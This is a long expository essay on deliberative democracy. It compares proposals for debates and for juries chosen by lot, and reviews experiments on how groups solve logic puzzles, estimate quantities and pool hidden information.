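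Manin gives four reasons for holding such debates. He expects better decisions, because criticism weeds out proposals that rest on false facts, bad logic or objectionable values. Debate should also make the public less fragmented, since people who get their news from different channels and websites have to learn what their opponents think in order to answer them. It makes complicated choices easier to grasp by reducing them to questions such as whether to cut the public deficit now or wait until the economy has recovered. Finally, it is a way of respecting the minority, who at least hear the reasons for a decision they must obey, after the majority has had to listen to the reasons against it.

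Free speech and a diverse membership may not be enough to ensure that a group hears opposing arguments. Manin imagines an assembly whose members differ in class, education and beliefs but all fear the same danger, and are discussing whether to reduce it by giving the police more powers. Each member thinks of a reason in favour that the others had missed, so their diversity only adds arguments on one side. Everyone is free to mention the drawbacks, but nobody has much reason to look for them. Anyone who does think of one may keep quiet, because people want others' approval and tend to go along with what the group seems to believe.

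Manin makes the same point against John Stuart Mill, who praised the Catholic Church for listening to a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. Manin replies that the Church also required someone to argue against the candidate, even when nobody would have volunteered.

The police example is invented, and some of the evidence Manin offers for his general argument is weak. He reports that the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment became more extreme, a result that later researchers mostly failed to confirm. Even if they had confirmed it, the result would fit his argument poorly, because the students had read evidence for both sides. Manin accepts that people can hear an opposing argument without considering it fairly, and suggests drawing special attention to arguments that go against their beliefs.

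In *La délibération politique*, a collection published after his death in 2024, Manin claims less about truth than the reference to better decisions in his 2017 essay might suggest. According to Niesen's (2025) review, he thought debate could show listeners the drawbacks of a view that had seemed obvious, after which each would decide alone. He did not expect debate to reveal the best answer, or everyone to recognise that answer once somebody had proposed it. An opponent who finds a serious fault is therefore useful even without a better plan.

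Manin wanted foundations and think tanks to stage debates outside election campaigns, each on a single question such as nuclear energy or assisted suicide. Experts, activists and representatives of associations would speak, and the audience could question them. He meant the debates to inform the public and did not propose that the audience decide the question.

### Bouricius's chain of allotted bodies

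Terrill Bouricius, a former politician from Vermont, proposes that some people draft a law and a separate audience vote on it. He would choose most of these people by lot (sortition). He thinks discussion helps people work out proposals but can spoil their final judgment, because groups may drift towards extremes or defer to high-status members.

One subject he thinks elected politicians neglect is the repair of water systems and other infrastructure, because raising it does not help them win elections. In his scheme, a state would deal with it as follows:

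1. An Agenda Council, whose members come from a lottery of volunteers, puts the subject on the agenda. Citizens can also force a subject onto the agenda by petition.
2. Other volunteers form Interest Panels of about a dozen people each, and every panel drafts its own bill. There are as many panels as the volunteers can fill.
3. A Review Panel of perhaps 150 people holds hearings, questions experts and combines the drafts into a final bill. Its members also come from a lottery of volunteers, but they cannot choose their subject. They work on one area of policy full time for about three years.
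4. A Policy Jury of at least 400 people hears a case for the bill and a case against it, then votes by secret ballot without any discussion. Service is compulsory except in cases of hardship, and lasts perhaps a week at most.

Bouricius adds a Rules Council, which sets procedures without knowing which future bills they will help or hurt. He also adds an Oversight Council, which supervises the staff. Under one arrangement he considers, the same staff present both cases to the jury, using arguments written by panel members on each side. The Oversight Council rules on complaints of bias and can dismiss staff.

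A close result is less reliable when the jury is small. In 95% of cases, a random jury of 400 will vote within about five percentage points of how the whole population would have voted after the same hearing. If one jury passes a bill by 52% to 48%, a second could easily reject it. Spada and Peixoto, in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, list small samples and the large share of people who decline the invitation among the main weaknesses of existing assemblies. Compulsory service would reduce refusals but not sampling error. Tuttle (2026), in *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?*, suggests putting an important proposal before several juries at once and treating disagreement between them as a warning that something went wrong earlier in the process. Agreement would show that the result did not depend on who happened to serve, but the juries could still all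 be mistaken.

In *L'autodestruction de la démocratie du public* (2026), Jean-Louis Missika and Gérard Grunberg argue that once randomly chosen citizens have learned about an issue, they no longer share the preferences of the public they are supposed to represent. Bouricius sees this change as the purpose of the jury, which should show what the public would decide if it had the time and information.

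### Sutherland and Kovner's competing proposals

Sutherland and his co-author Alex Kovner would keep elections, partly because a system run entirely by lot would leave nearly all citizens with no role in making laws. In their scheme, voters elect a legislature, fairly small groups of legislators can propose laws, and large juries choose between the proposals.

Kovner uses the term "superminority" for a group of legislators that is smaller than a majority but large enough to send its own bill to a jury. The majority cannot block the bill. A commenter on *Democracy Should Just Work* (Kovner, 2021) gave the threshold as 17%, which would allow at most five groups if each legislator joined only one. The groups publish competing bills on the same subject, and their advocates argue before a jury. The jurors listen, reflect without discussing the bills, and vote. They cannot amend them.

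In the comments on *Some Problems of Citizens' Assemblies* (Kovner and Sutherland, 2021), Sutherland compares this arrangement to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts it and the other chooses a slice. The legislators cannot pass their own bill, and a rival group may offer the jury a better one, so they have reason to write a bill that most jurors would accept.

Kovner also wants jurors to decide independently. In an October 2020 post, Kovner draws on the argumentative theory of reasoning to argue that they should never have to justify their decisions. Confirmation bias gives some support to this idea, but if jurors never explained themselves, nobody would find out when they had misunderstood the case.

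Sutherland said in 2025 that he didn't believe anyone had tested how people's preferences change when they hear advocates debate and then reflect in silence.

### Choosing the advocates and the options

Under the superminority rule, politicians earn the right to address a jury by winning elections. Bouricius objects that parties competing for votes gain by making one another look bad. He says that when he was a legislator, his first priority with another party's bill was to find grounds for attacking that party. He also expects jurors to favour the party they recently voted for. Kovner replies that parties will form under any system, so it is safer to make them answer to both voters and juries.

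Sutherland adds that voters would come to judge parties by their record with juries, much as shoppers look at a seller's ratings. Bouricius sees no evidence for this, because party loyalty is usually a matter of identity. All three men admit they are guessing how parties would behave under new rules.

A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that anyone will argue against changing the law. In Manin's police example, five groups of legislators might offer the jury five different ways of giving the police more powers. Unless one group defended the existing law, the jurors would hear mostly about which version was best and little about whether they needed any of them. The Athenians avoided this problem by electing people to defend the old law, and Sutherland and Kovner could add the same step to their proposal.

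Bouricius's staff would always present a case against the bill, but they might present it badly because they did not believe it or because it threatened their own department. Bouricius acknowledges that officials might steer the jury, and relies on the Oversight Council to prevent this.

Whoever chooses the speakers also influences which opinions seem worth considering. *The Constitutive Power of Public Debate* (Lambek, 2024) describes a 2018 debate in Toronto on whether the future of Western politics was populist or liberal. The speakers were Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, so both sides came from the political right. Organisers can also include too wide a range of opinions. If they give equal time to someone who denies that vaccines are safe, viewers may conclude that scientists are divided.

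American broadcasters faced these problems under the fairness doctrine, which until 1987 required them to present opposing views on controversial public issues. Manin cites the doctrine as a precedent but concedes that it led stations to avoid controversial subjects and that people repeatedly went to court over what counted as an opposing view.

Manin also admits that debating for and against simplifies an issue, though he considers this partly an advantage. Jurors may like one part of a bill and dislike another. Bouricius's Review Panel can combine the best parts of several drafts before the jury sees them. Kovner thinks combining drafts would lead to bargaining and groupthink, and expects competing legislators to borrow good ideas without being told to.

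Offering the jury several bills gives it more choice, but the result then depends on the voting rule. Suppose 40% of jurors support one bill and the rest divide equally between two similar alternatives. If each juror has a single vote, the first bill wins, even if the other 60% all prefer either alternative to it. Voting for or against each bill in turn would avoid this, but the jury might then approve two bills that conflict.

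### What silent jurors cannot tell one another

Bouricius writes that letting everyone speak was valuable in the Athenian assembly because a single piece of information could change a result, while a single vote almost never did. The final jury he proposes gives up this benefit. Suppose a juror in the water case repairs pipes for a living and knows that the material named in the bill cracks in cold weather. She can vote against the bill, but she can't tell the other 399 jurors why.

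Bouricius answers that people with useful knowledge can join an Interest Panel while others are still drafting the law. This helps only if the juror had heard about the bill by then and realised that she knew something important, which she may not realise until she hears the advocates. If jurors could question the advocates, as Manin would allow his audience to do, she could ask about cold weather in front of everyone without arguing for either side.

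*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition* describes a similar scheme in which juries of 500 to 1,000 people choose between legislators' proposals. The author, a researcher who appears in the comments as Kai, would let jurors discuss the proposals because deliberative polls suggest that discussion increases knowledge and reduces polarisation. Kai is willing to drop the discussion if better evidence counts against it.

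### Skilled speakers and the Sicilian expedition

The best-known failure of Athenian debate shows that an audience can hear an opposing speaker and still decide badly. In 415 BCE, the assembly voted to send a fleet to Sicily and met again a few days later to discuss the preparations. Nicias, one of the appointed generals, urged the citizens to abandon the plan. Alcibiades, another general, defended it and made the Sicilian cities sound weak and divided.

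According to Thucydides, Nicias then tried to put people off by telling them what an enormous force they would need. The audience took this as advice on how to make the expedition safe and became keener. Those who still disagreed kept quiet for fear of seeming unpatriotic. The Athenians voted for the larger force and lost nearly all of it two years later.

The debate over the Sicilian expedition had what Manin asks for, including an experienced opponent who criticised the proposal directly. A secret ballot like the one in the courts would have protected citizens who were afraid to vote against the expedition, but it would not have corrected what Alcibiades said about Sicily or stopped Nicias's tactic from backfiring. In the earlier Mytilene debate, Diodotus had complained that Athenians distrusted speakers so much that even someone with good advice had to lie to be believed.

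Sutherland and Kovner hope that competition will keep advocates honest. They expect voters to judge legislators mainly by whether they persuade juries, and compare this to judging prosecutors by their success in court. A reader replied that a good prosecutor seeks justice, discloses facts that help the defence and sometimes drops a case. An advocate whose career depends on winning has little reason to do any of this. The organisers could require advocates to disclose unwelcome facts, but would find it harder to police an overconfident forecast like the one Alcibiades gave.

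The Athenian record cannot be used to measure how accurate these audiences were, because the votes on Mytilene and Sicily cannot simply be scored as right or wrong. Whether to spare the people of Mytilene was largely a moral question, and nobody can know whether killing them would have prevented later revolts. The Sicilian expedition failed, but Thucydides blamed this less on a misjudgment of the enemy than on decisions Athenians made at home after the fleet had left. He also chose which debates to describe, and wrote the speeches partly according to what he thought each occasion required. No second assembly discussed the same questions in small groups, so the listeners' votes cannot be compared with the results of such discussion.

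The historian Josiah Ober, whom Bouricius cites, argues that Athens flourished partly because its institutions drew on knowledge scattered among its citizens. If he is right, Athens's success is evidence for the system as a whole, in which any citizen could tell the assembly what he knew. A jury that must stay silent would lose some of that knowledge.

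## Groups solving logic puzzles and estimating facts

A logic puzzle has one correct answer, so researchers can check whether a group found it, which nobody can do for the Athenian votes. Psychologists have used these puzzles for decades to compare people working alone with people working in groups. Everyone in the groups both argues and judges, so the results bear on whether people who have defended a wrong answer can still recognise a better one.

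One puzzle comes from a 1986 article by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because the puzzle doesn't reveal whether Linda is married. The correct answer is "yes", and anyone who sees why can prove it to a doubter:

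1. Linda is either married or unmarried.
2. If she is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried.
3. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Whether or not Linda is married, a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The doubter was right that nobody can tell if Linda is married, and her only mistake was thinking that the answer depends on it. She doesn't have to trust the person explaining this, because she can check each step herself.

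Psychologists call a problem demonstrable if someone who has the correct answer can prove it to others using knowledge they share. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this. The group must accept a common system of rules, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. In groups that meet these conditions, one member with the correct answer is usually enough to persuade the rest, a pattern known as "truth wins".

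The bat-and-ball problem is also demonstrable. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

### The Wason card task

The most famous of these puzzles is a card task that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

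Most people choose E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. An odd number on the back of the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows even numbers to go with consonants as well as vowels.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of college students who worked alone solved the Wason selection task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Voting could not have produced this result, because a majority of five independent voters who each have a 9% chance of being right will be right less than 1% of the time. Even if every group had adopted the correct answer whenever one member could find it alone, only about 40% of groups that size would have succeeded, so many of the groups must have worked out the answer together.

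Other researchers have found smaller gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one experiment in which the success rate was 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and another in which the rates were 20% and 63%.

The gain was smaller still in a much larger study, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023), in which 500 groups of two to five people discussed the task by typing messages online. Participants answered alone, chatted for a few minutes and then answered again. The proportion of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. Nearly all the participants were paid online workers. In a pilot with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, the proportion rose from 19% to 57%, and the researchers suspect that the volunteers were more dedicated. The groups also did not have to agree on an answer, so unconvinced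 members could keep their original one.

In 44% of the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had started with it. This supports the idea that groups can work out an answer together, although the study had no comparison group of people who reconsidered their answers alone. The researchers left out 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, so the remaining groups may have been better than average.

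Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) reanalysed the same conversations in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* and found that groups improved more if their members had started with a greater variety of answers. Groups of three or more also improved more than pairs, apparently because they had more answers to compare. The link between variety and improvement fits Mercier's view that discussion helps most when people disagree, but it is only a correlation, and groups with varied answers may have differed in other ways.

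### Arguments or confidence

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether truth appears to win simply because people who are right sound more certain. They presented arguments in writing, without phrases such as "it's obvious". They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After answering each problem, the students read an earlier participant's argument and could change their answer.

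Students who were wrong switched to the correct answer in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after reading an argument for it. In 35 cases, students who were right read an argument for the usual wrong answer, and none of them changed their minds.

The researchers found the same pattern when they gave the Paul and Linda puzzle to people online. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading a correct argument, while none of the 19 who had understood the puzzle were talked out of the right answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer switched about as often as those who had been less sure.

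To check that the logic, not the wording, had persuaded people, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. This made "cannot be determined" correct, because the answer depends on whether Linda is married. They showed people the same argument for "yes" as before, and only one of the 26 who had the right answer accepted it.

In another experiment, Swiss students solved the Paul and Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The proportion who answered correctly rose from 22% to 63%. The correct answer prevailed in all 11 groups where at least one member had understood the puzzle, even though someone else was the most confident member in four of them. In five groups, a single person convinced others who had all agreed on the wrong answer.

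The researchers left out one group that had a correct member but settled on "cannot be determined". Its members argued that widowed people, for example, might not count as either married or unmarried. They understood the logic but rejected the first step of the proof, so they did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's condition that a group's members share the same rules.

Some students may also have accepted the answer without fully understanding it. When the students later worked alone on two similar puzzles, one with the answer "cannot be determined", only 39% solved both.

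Earlier studies had found that confident people could lead a group to the wrong answer. In 1993, Iris Levin and Sara Druyan found that children who were confident but wrong could convince their classmates on some problems. In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs solve problems that included easy mathematics. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where that partner was right, and in seven of the 12 where that partner was wrong. In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that confidence influenced discussions more than correctness did. People who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were unsure of it.

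Trouche and colleagues point out that in some experiments people could choose the right answer by luck. Those people would probably be unsure of their answer and unable to explain it, so they would be unlikely to persuade others. In their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues counted people as correct only if they had understood the problem. They chose problems on which arguments were especially likely to matter, and they accept that confidence may matter more on other problems. Their results show that people can ignore confidence and follow a proof, but the earlier studies suggest that a group may never hear the proof if the person who could give it is hesitant.

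### Discussion compared with silence

People in a group also see one another's answers, which might be enough to change their minds without any argument. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups averaging 19 people. The students worked alone on the bat-and-ball problem and the Paul and Linda puzzle for about five minutes each. Then students in six of the groups discussed the problems with the people sitting around them, while those in the other six could only show one another their answers.

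On the Paul and Linda puzzle, the silent groups did not improve, while correct answers spread rapidly through the groups that talked. On the bat-and-ball problem, the silent groups improved slowly, but no faster than when they had been working alone. The right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour even in two discussion groups where only two of 14 people and three of 24 started with it. But one group in which nobody had solved the problem stayed wrong throughout.

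To test the effect of a majority by itself, the researchers then told people online that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes" to the Paul and Linda puzzle. Nobody who had given the wrong answer changed it. Authority had more influence. When the researchers told people the correct answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and adding an argument raised this to 78%. But only seven of the 22 people who had accepted the answer on authority alone could explain it, so most of them would have had little argument to offer anyone else.

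Two of these experiments come close to the forum Sutherland proposes, in which people hear both sides and decide without discussion. Trouche and colleagues showed 60 people online one argument for the correct answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle and one for the usual wrong answer. Of the 50 who had given the usual wrong answer, 42% switched to the correct one, and none of the five who had understood the puzzle changed their minds. When Claidière and colleagues also told participants what most people had answered, 62% of those who were wrong switched if the majority supported the correct argument and 47% if it opposed it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

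Silent readers therefore judged the opposing arguments well, but about half of those who began with a wrong answer kept it. In face-to-face groups, people nearly always accepted the correct answer once a member could explain it. This favours Mercier and Landemore's claim that people benefit from being able to object and hear a reply. The comparison is not exact, because the groups had different members, had more time and could hear the correct argument more than once.

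A simple model from Claidière and colleagues shows how much repetition could matter. In each generation, 10% of people solve a puzzle alone, and the rest hear arguments from random members of the previous generation. Assume that anyone who hears at least one correct argument has a 50% chance of accepting it and being able to pass it on. If people hear only one argument each, the proportion *p* who are right settles where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *p*, which is about 18%. If they hear three, it settles at about half, because they are much more likely to hear a correct one. Advocates could also use repetition, without letting the audience speak.

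Discussion also works in much larger groups. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports an experiment at science fairs in 11 French towns, with 1,958 people in 33 groups of about 20 to 210. Each group worked on one problem in silence for about five minutes and then discussed it for ten. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Paul and Linda puzzle and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem. Of the 13 groups that worked on these problems, only two had a majority with the right answer before the discussion, and all 13 did afterwards.

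No group at the fairs stayed silent throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have found the answer with ten more minutes to think. Results from the silent groups in Lyon suggest that few would have solved the Paul and Linda puzzle but some would have solved the bat-and-ball problem.

### Estimating facts

Nobody can prove to a neighbour how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building without looking it up. On questions like this, people can combine their guesses and let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Discussion can improve the individual guesses and still make their average worse, as in this example where the correct answer is 73:

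| | Guesses | Average individual error | Average of the guesses | Error of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 20, 40, 90, 130 | 40 | 70 | 3 |
| After discussion | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 6.5 | 67.5 | 5.5 |

At first the guesses are far apart, but the low ones almost cancel out the high ones. After the discussion everyone is closer to the truth, but three of the four guesses are too low and only one is slightly too high, so less of the error cancels and the average is less accurate. The discussion helps each person who relies on their own guess, but harms an organiser who only wants the average.

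Mercier and Claidière asked some groups to estimate the number of lifts (73) and others the number of goals scored in the 2010 World Cup (145). Nearly everyone guessed too few lifts at first. Discussion moved the guesses upwards, which reduced the average individual error from 55 to 48 and made the group's average more accurate in all six groups. On the World Cup question, discussion mainly led people to abandon the most extreme guesses. The average individual error fell from 96 to 52, but the group's average became more accurate in two groups and less accurate in the other two.

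In nine of these ten groups, people moved further towards the correct answer than towards their group's original average, so they were not simply moving towards the middle. But ten groups and two questions are too few to predict when discussion will improve an average.

A larger experiment found a clearer benefit. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first guessed alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone guessed all eight again alone.

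The researchers compared the answers of 280 groups with complete results. The average of four group answers, from 20 people in all, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. A second chance to guess cannot explain this, because averaging people's second guesses on the four questions that nobody had discussed reduced the error by less than 3%.

Discussion made guesses within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so the errors of different groups could still cancel out. The average of only five revised guesses, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first guesses. These results favour holding many small, separate discussions and then combining the answers, although the researchers did not compare this with a single large discussion.

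The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them how they had reached agreement. The students gave the highest ratings, averaging 7.7 out of 10, to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and ratings between 6 and 7 to following whoever had sounded most confident. People are not always aware of what influenced them, but the ratings suggest that both played a part.

Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a follow-up study of what the better groups did, a 2025 preprint by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, in which groups discussed similar questions in online chatrooms. Groups did better when they broke a question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, they might compare it with a building, then estimate the number of storeys and the height of each. The researchers taught this method to 30 groups and told another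 30 to share their individual estimates. The first 30 were more accurate, though the benefit was fairly small. People who used the method alone did not do as well, even after the researchers averaged their answers, so group members seem to have improved one another's calculations.

### From puzzles to politics

Political questions can also have answers that researchers can check. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students in Pittsburgh judge whether statements were true or false. Half the statements were about general knowledge or policy, such as whether unemployment had fallen since Donald Trump took office in 2017. The other half were politicians' claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated clearly true or false. Groups of five decided by majority vote, some after chatting online for up to three minutes and others without chatting. Each member earned a dollar if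 the group was right.

The researchers classed statements as easy, medium or hard according to how many students had judged them correctly before the group vote. The table gives the percentage of correct votes and decisions.

| Statements | Individual votes without chat | Individual votes after chat | Group decisions without chat | Group decisions after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
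| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 60% | 53% | 60% |

On easy statements, chatting made individuals more accurate but groups less accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem helps to explain why. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, as it was in the groups that did not chat. Chatting raised individual accuracy to 81%. If the votes had stayed as independent, the majority would have been right about 95% of the time, but it was right only 83% of the time. This suggests that chatting made members more likely to make the same mistake.

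On hard statements, most students were wrong at first, so voting without discussion made the groups less accurate than individuals. Chatting doubled the groups' success rate, but they were still wrong more often than right. The loss on easy statements was statistically clear only for the general-knowledge and policy statements, and the gain on hard statements was clear only for politicians' claims. The organisers of a real forum would also find this result difficult to use, because they would not know beforehand which questions most members were likely to get wrong.

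Even on logic problems, groups can go wrong when everybody finds the conclusion plausible. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Half worked alone and half in groups of three to five. Groups did slightly better overall, averaging 6.1 correct answers compared with 5.7 for individuals, but they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

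One of these arguments had the premises that no writers are actresses and that some actresses are famous women, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could still be true if every writer were a famous woman. Group members all believed the conclusion, so none had much reason to look for the flaw. In this experiment and a second one with 115 students, groups improved only on valid arguments. Part of that improvement may have come from groups becoming more willing to accept arguments in general, rather than better at telling good ones from bad.

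*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) compared the results from these 115 students with those from another 111, who judged arguments for and against abortion. Each student answered alone and then in a group. Groups again did better than individuals, getting 78% correct compared with 71% on the factual arguments, and 77% compared with 67% on the abortion arguments. "Truth wins" best fitted the groups' answers on the factual arguments, while majority rule was a better fit on abortion. The researchers tentatively suggest that members may have been defending their position on abortion instead of judging the logic.

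The evidence for this contrast is weak. In the abortion study, 92% of the students were on the same side, and about two-thirds of the groups had no opponent of abortion. The researchers also measured how well the patterns fitted in different ways, using a share of all group answers in the factual study but a share of correct group answers in the abortion study. When only one member had started with the right answer, groups did not reliably adopt it in either study. They did so in 27% of cases on the factual arguments and in seven of 17 cases on abortion. With only two possible answers, some of the students who were right may have been guessing, and others may have been unable to explain why an argument failed.

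Laughlin and Ellis's conditions help show which parts of a political debate resemble the puzzles. If a member of a citizens' assembly notices that the figures in a budget do not add up, she can prove it to the others with arithmetic they all accept. A member who thinks a higher minimum wage would reduce employment would find that harder to prove, because the others may not know enough about statistics to judge the studies he cites, and economists may disagree about the methods. Even if everyone accepted his forecast, they could still disagree about how many lost jobs higher pay would justify.

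Mercier and Claidière included two questions of value in their experiment, one of which was how much compensation to give someone who loses a little finger in an accident at work. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the replies with, so they decided they could not draw strong conclusions from them.

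## Groups whose members each hold different facts

People discussing a logic puzzle all have the same information, but people discussing politics usually know different facts. Supporters of deliberation hope that discussion will bring those facts together.

Suppose three people must choose between two sites for a clinic. Site B has four advantages, and all three people know them. Site A has six, but each person knows only two of them, and no two people know the same ones. If every advantage counts equally, each person alone prefers B by four to two. If they pool what they know, they prefer A by six to four.

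Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only if they pool facts that each holds alone. If these three people vote without talking, they unanimously choose the worse site. Adding voters with the same kind of information would not help, since the Condorcet jury theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time. Giving extra weight to confident voters would not help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example in which three people all know two facts that point to guilt, and each knows a different one of three facts that point to innocence. Each person leans towards guilty, so even a weighted vote convicts, although the evidence as a whole favours acquittal.

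### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves the problem. Students at Miami University in Ohio read about three invented candidates for student president, handed back the descriptions, and met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each description was neutral.

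In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. In some of these groups, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. The researchers told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups that had read everything, but in only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the groups whose information favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Students in the divided groups also remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, although most of them had read those points before the discussion. The seven divided groups that chose A all happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

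Stasser and Titus called A the best candidate only because the group's combined information favoured him, and did not claim that he was the correct choice. Their experiment therefore measures whether a group uses what its members know. A real group could pool everything its members know and still be wrong because they all lack an important fact.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The difference varies between experiments, and in the student president study it was four- to fivefold. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on facts everyone knew, but they did not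 necessarily make better decisions.

Researchers still rely on this meta-analysis, for example in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026). A newer one, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, is much narrower. It combines nine studies by a single team, mostly to see whether men and women differ in how strongly they stick to their first preference.

### Why groups overlook what one member knows

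Some of the failure would occur even if everyone were impartial, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each person choosing the clinic site has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three will come up with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 78%, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one person.

To prefer site A, each member must hear at least three of the four advantages that only the others know. Assuming nobody is trying to persuade anyone, the chance of this is about 18%. If people mentioned 80% of what they knew, the chance would be about 82%.

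In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that groups of three talked more about the facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Going over familiar facts may therefore do harm mainly by taking up time.

Members also repeat familiar facts more often and can confirm them for one another, which makes those facts seem more accurate and important. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people failing to allow for repetition. Even an impartial person could make this mistake by treating a fact she has heard three times as stronger evidence than one she has heard once.

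Persuasion adds to these difficulties. Stasser and Titus suggested that groups expect their members to argue for the option they prefer. In a hidden profile, most members start out preferring the wrong option, so they mostly mention facts that support it. They may also reach agreement before exchanging much information. In a later experiment, one group chose a candidate by comparing preferences, without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

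Even a complete exchange of facts may not lead a group to the best choice. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information and then a written discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. They valued information more when it supported their first preference, and so tended to keep that preference.

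In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the others. They asked students to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The facts came either in one complete list or in three partial lists, each favouring the same inferior candidate.

| What participants did before the final choice | Found the best candidate |
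|---|---|
| Read the complete list | 87% of 15 people |
| Read all three partial lists together | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one partial list, stated a preference, then read the other two | 25% of 16 people |
| Read one partial list each, stated a preference, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

People who read the three lists together saw the shared facts three times but did almost as well as those who read each fact once, so repetition alone seems to have done little harm here. Forming a preference too early did much more harm, although the numbers are small. The researchers also labelled the first list "your information" for those who had to state a preference, so these people may have trusted it partly because they thought of it as theirs.

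The researchers then calculated how groups of three would do if their members exchanged every fact but each still had only a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Groups that voted by majority would choose correctly 16% of the time. If one correct member could always convince the others, they would do so 58% of the time. Sticking to a first preference might explain most of the failure in groups that follow the majority, but it would leave much of the failure unexplained in groups where a correct member can convince the others.

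These results count against part of Sutherland's argument for separate judges. Most of the people who stated a preference before reading the other lists judged badly, even though they had not argued with anyone. Jurors in his forum could make the same mistake if the first speaker won them over before they had heard the rest. The people who read all three lists before choosing are closer to the impartial judges he wants, and they differed from the first group in not having formed a preference beforehand.

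Of these causes, only arguing for one's first preference comes directly from trying to persuade others. Discounting unwelcome facts is a failure of evaluation, and members can do it without speaking. Even if all the members were impartial, they would still be more likely to mention familiar facts, repetition would still have an effect, and people would still forget things.

Common goals don't remove the problem either. In Lightle, Kagel and Arkes's *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had the same reasons to value each option and a financial incentive, but the groups still chose an inferior option most of the time. Competition probably makes matters worse. According to Faulmüller and colleagues, Toma and Butera's *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* found that members with competitive aims were more reluctant to give up their first preference than members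 with cooperative aims.

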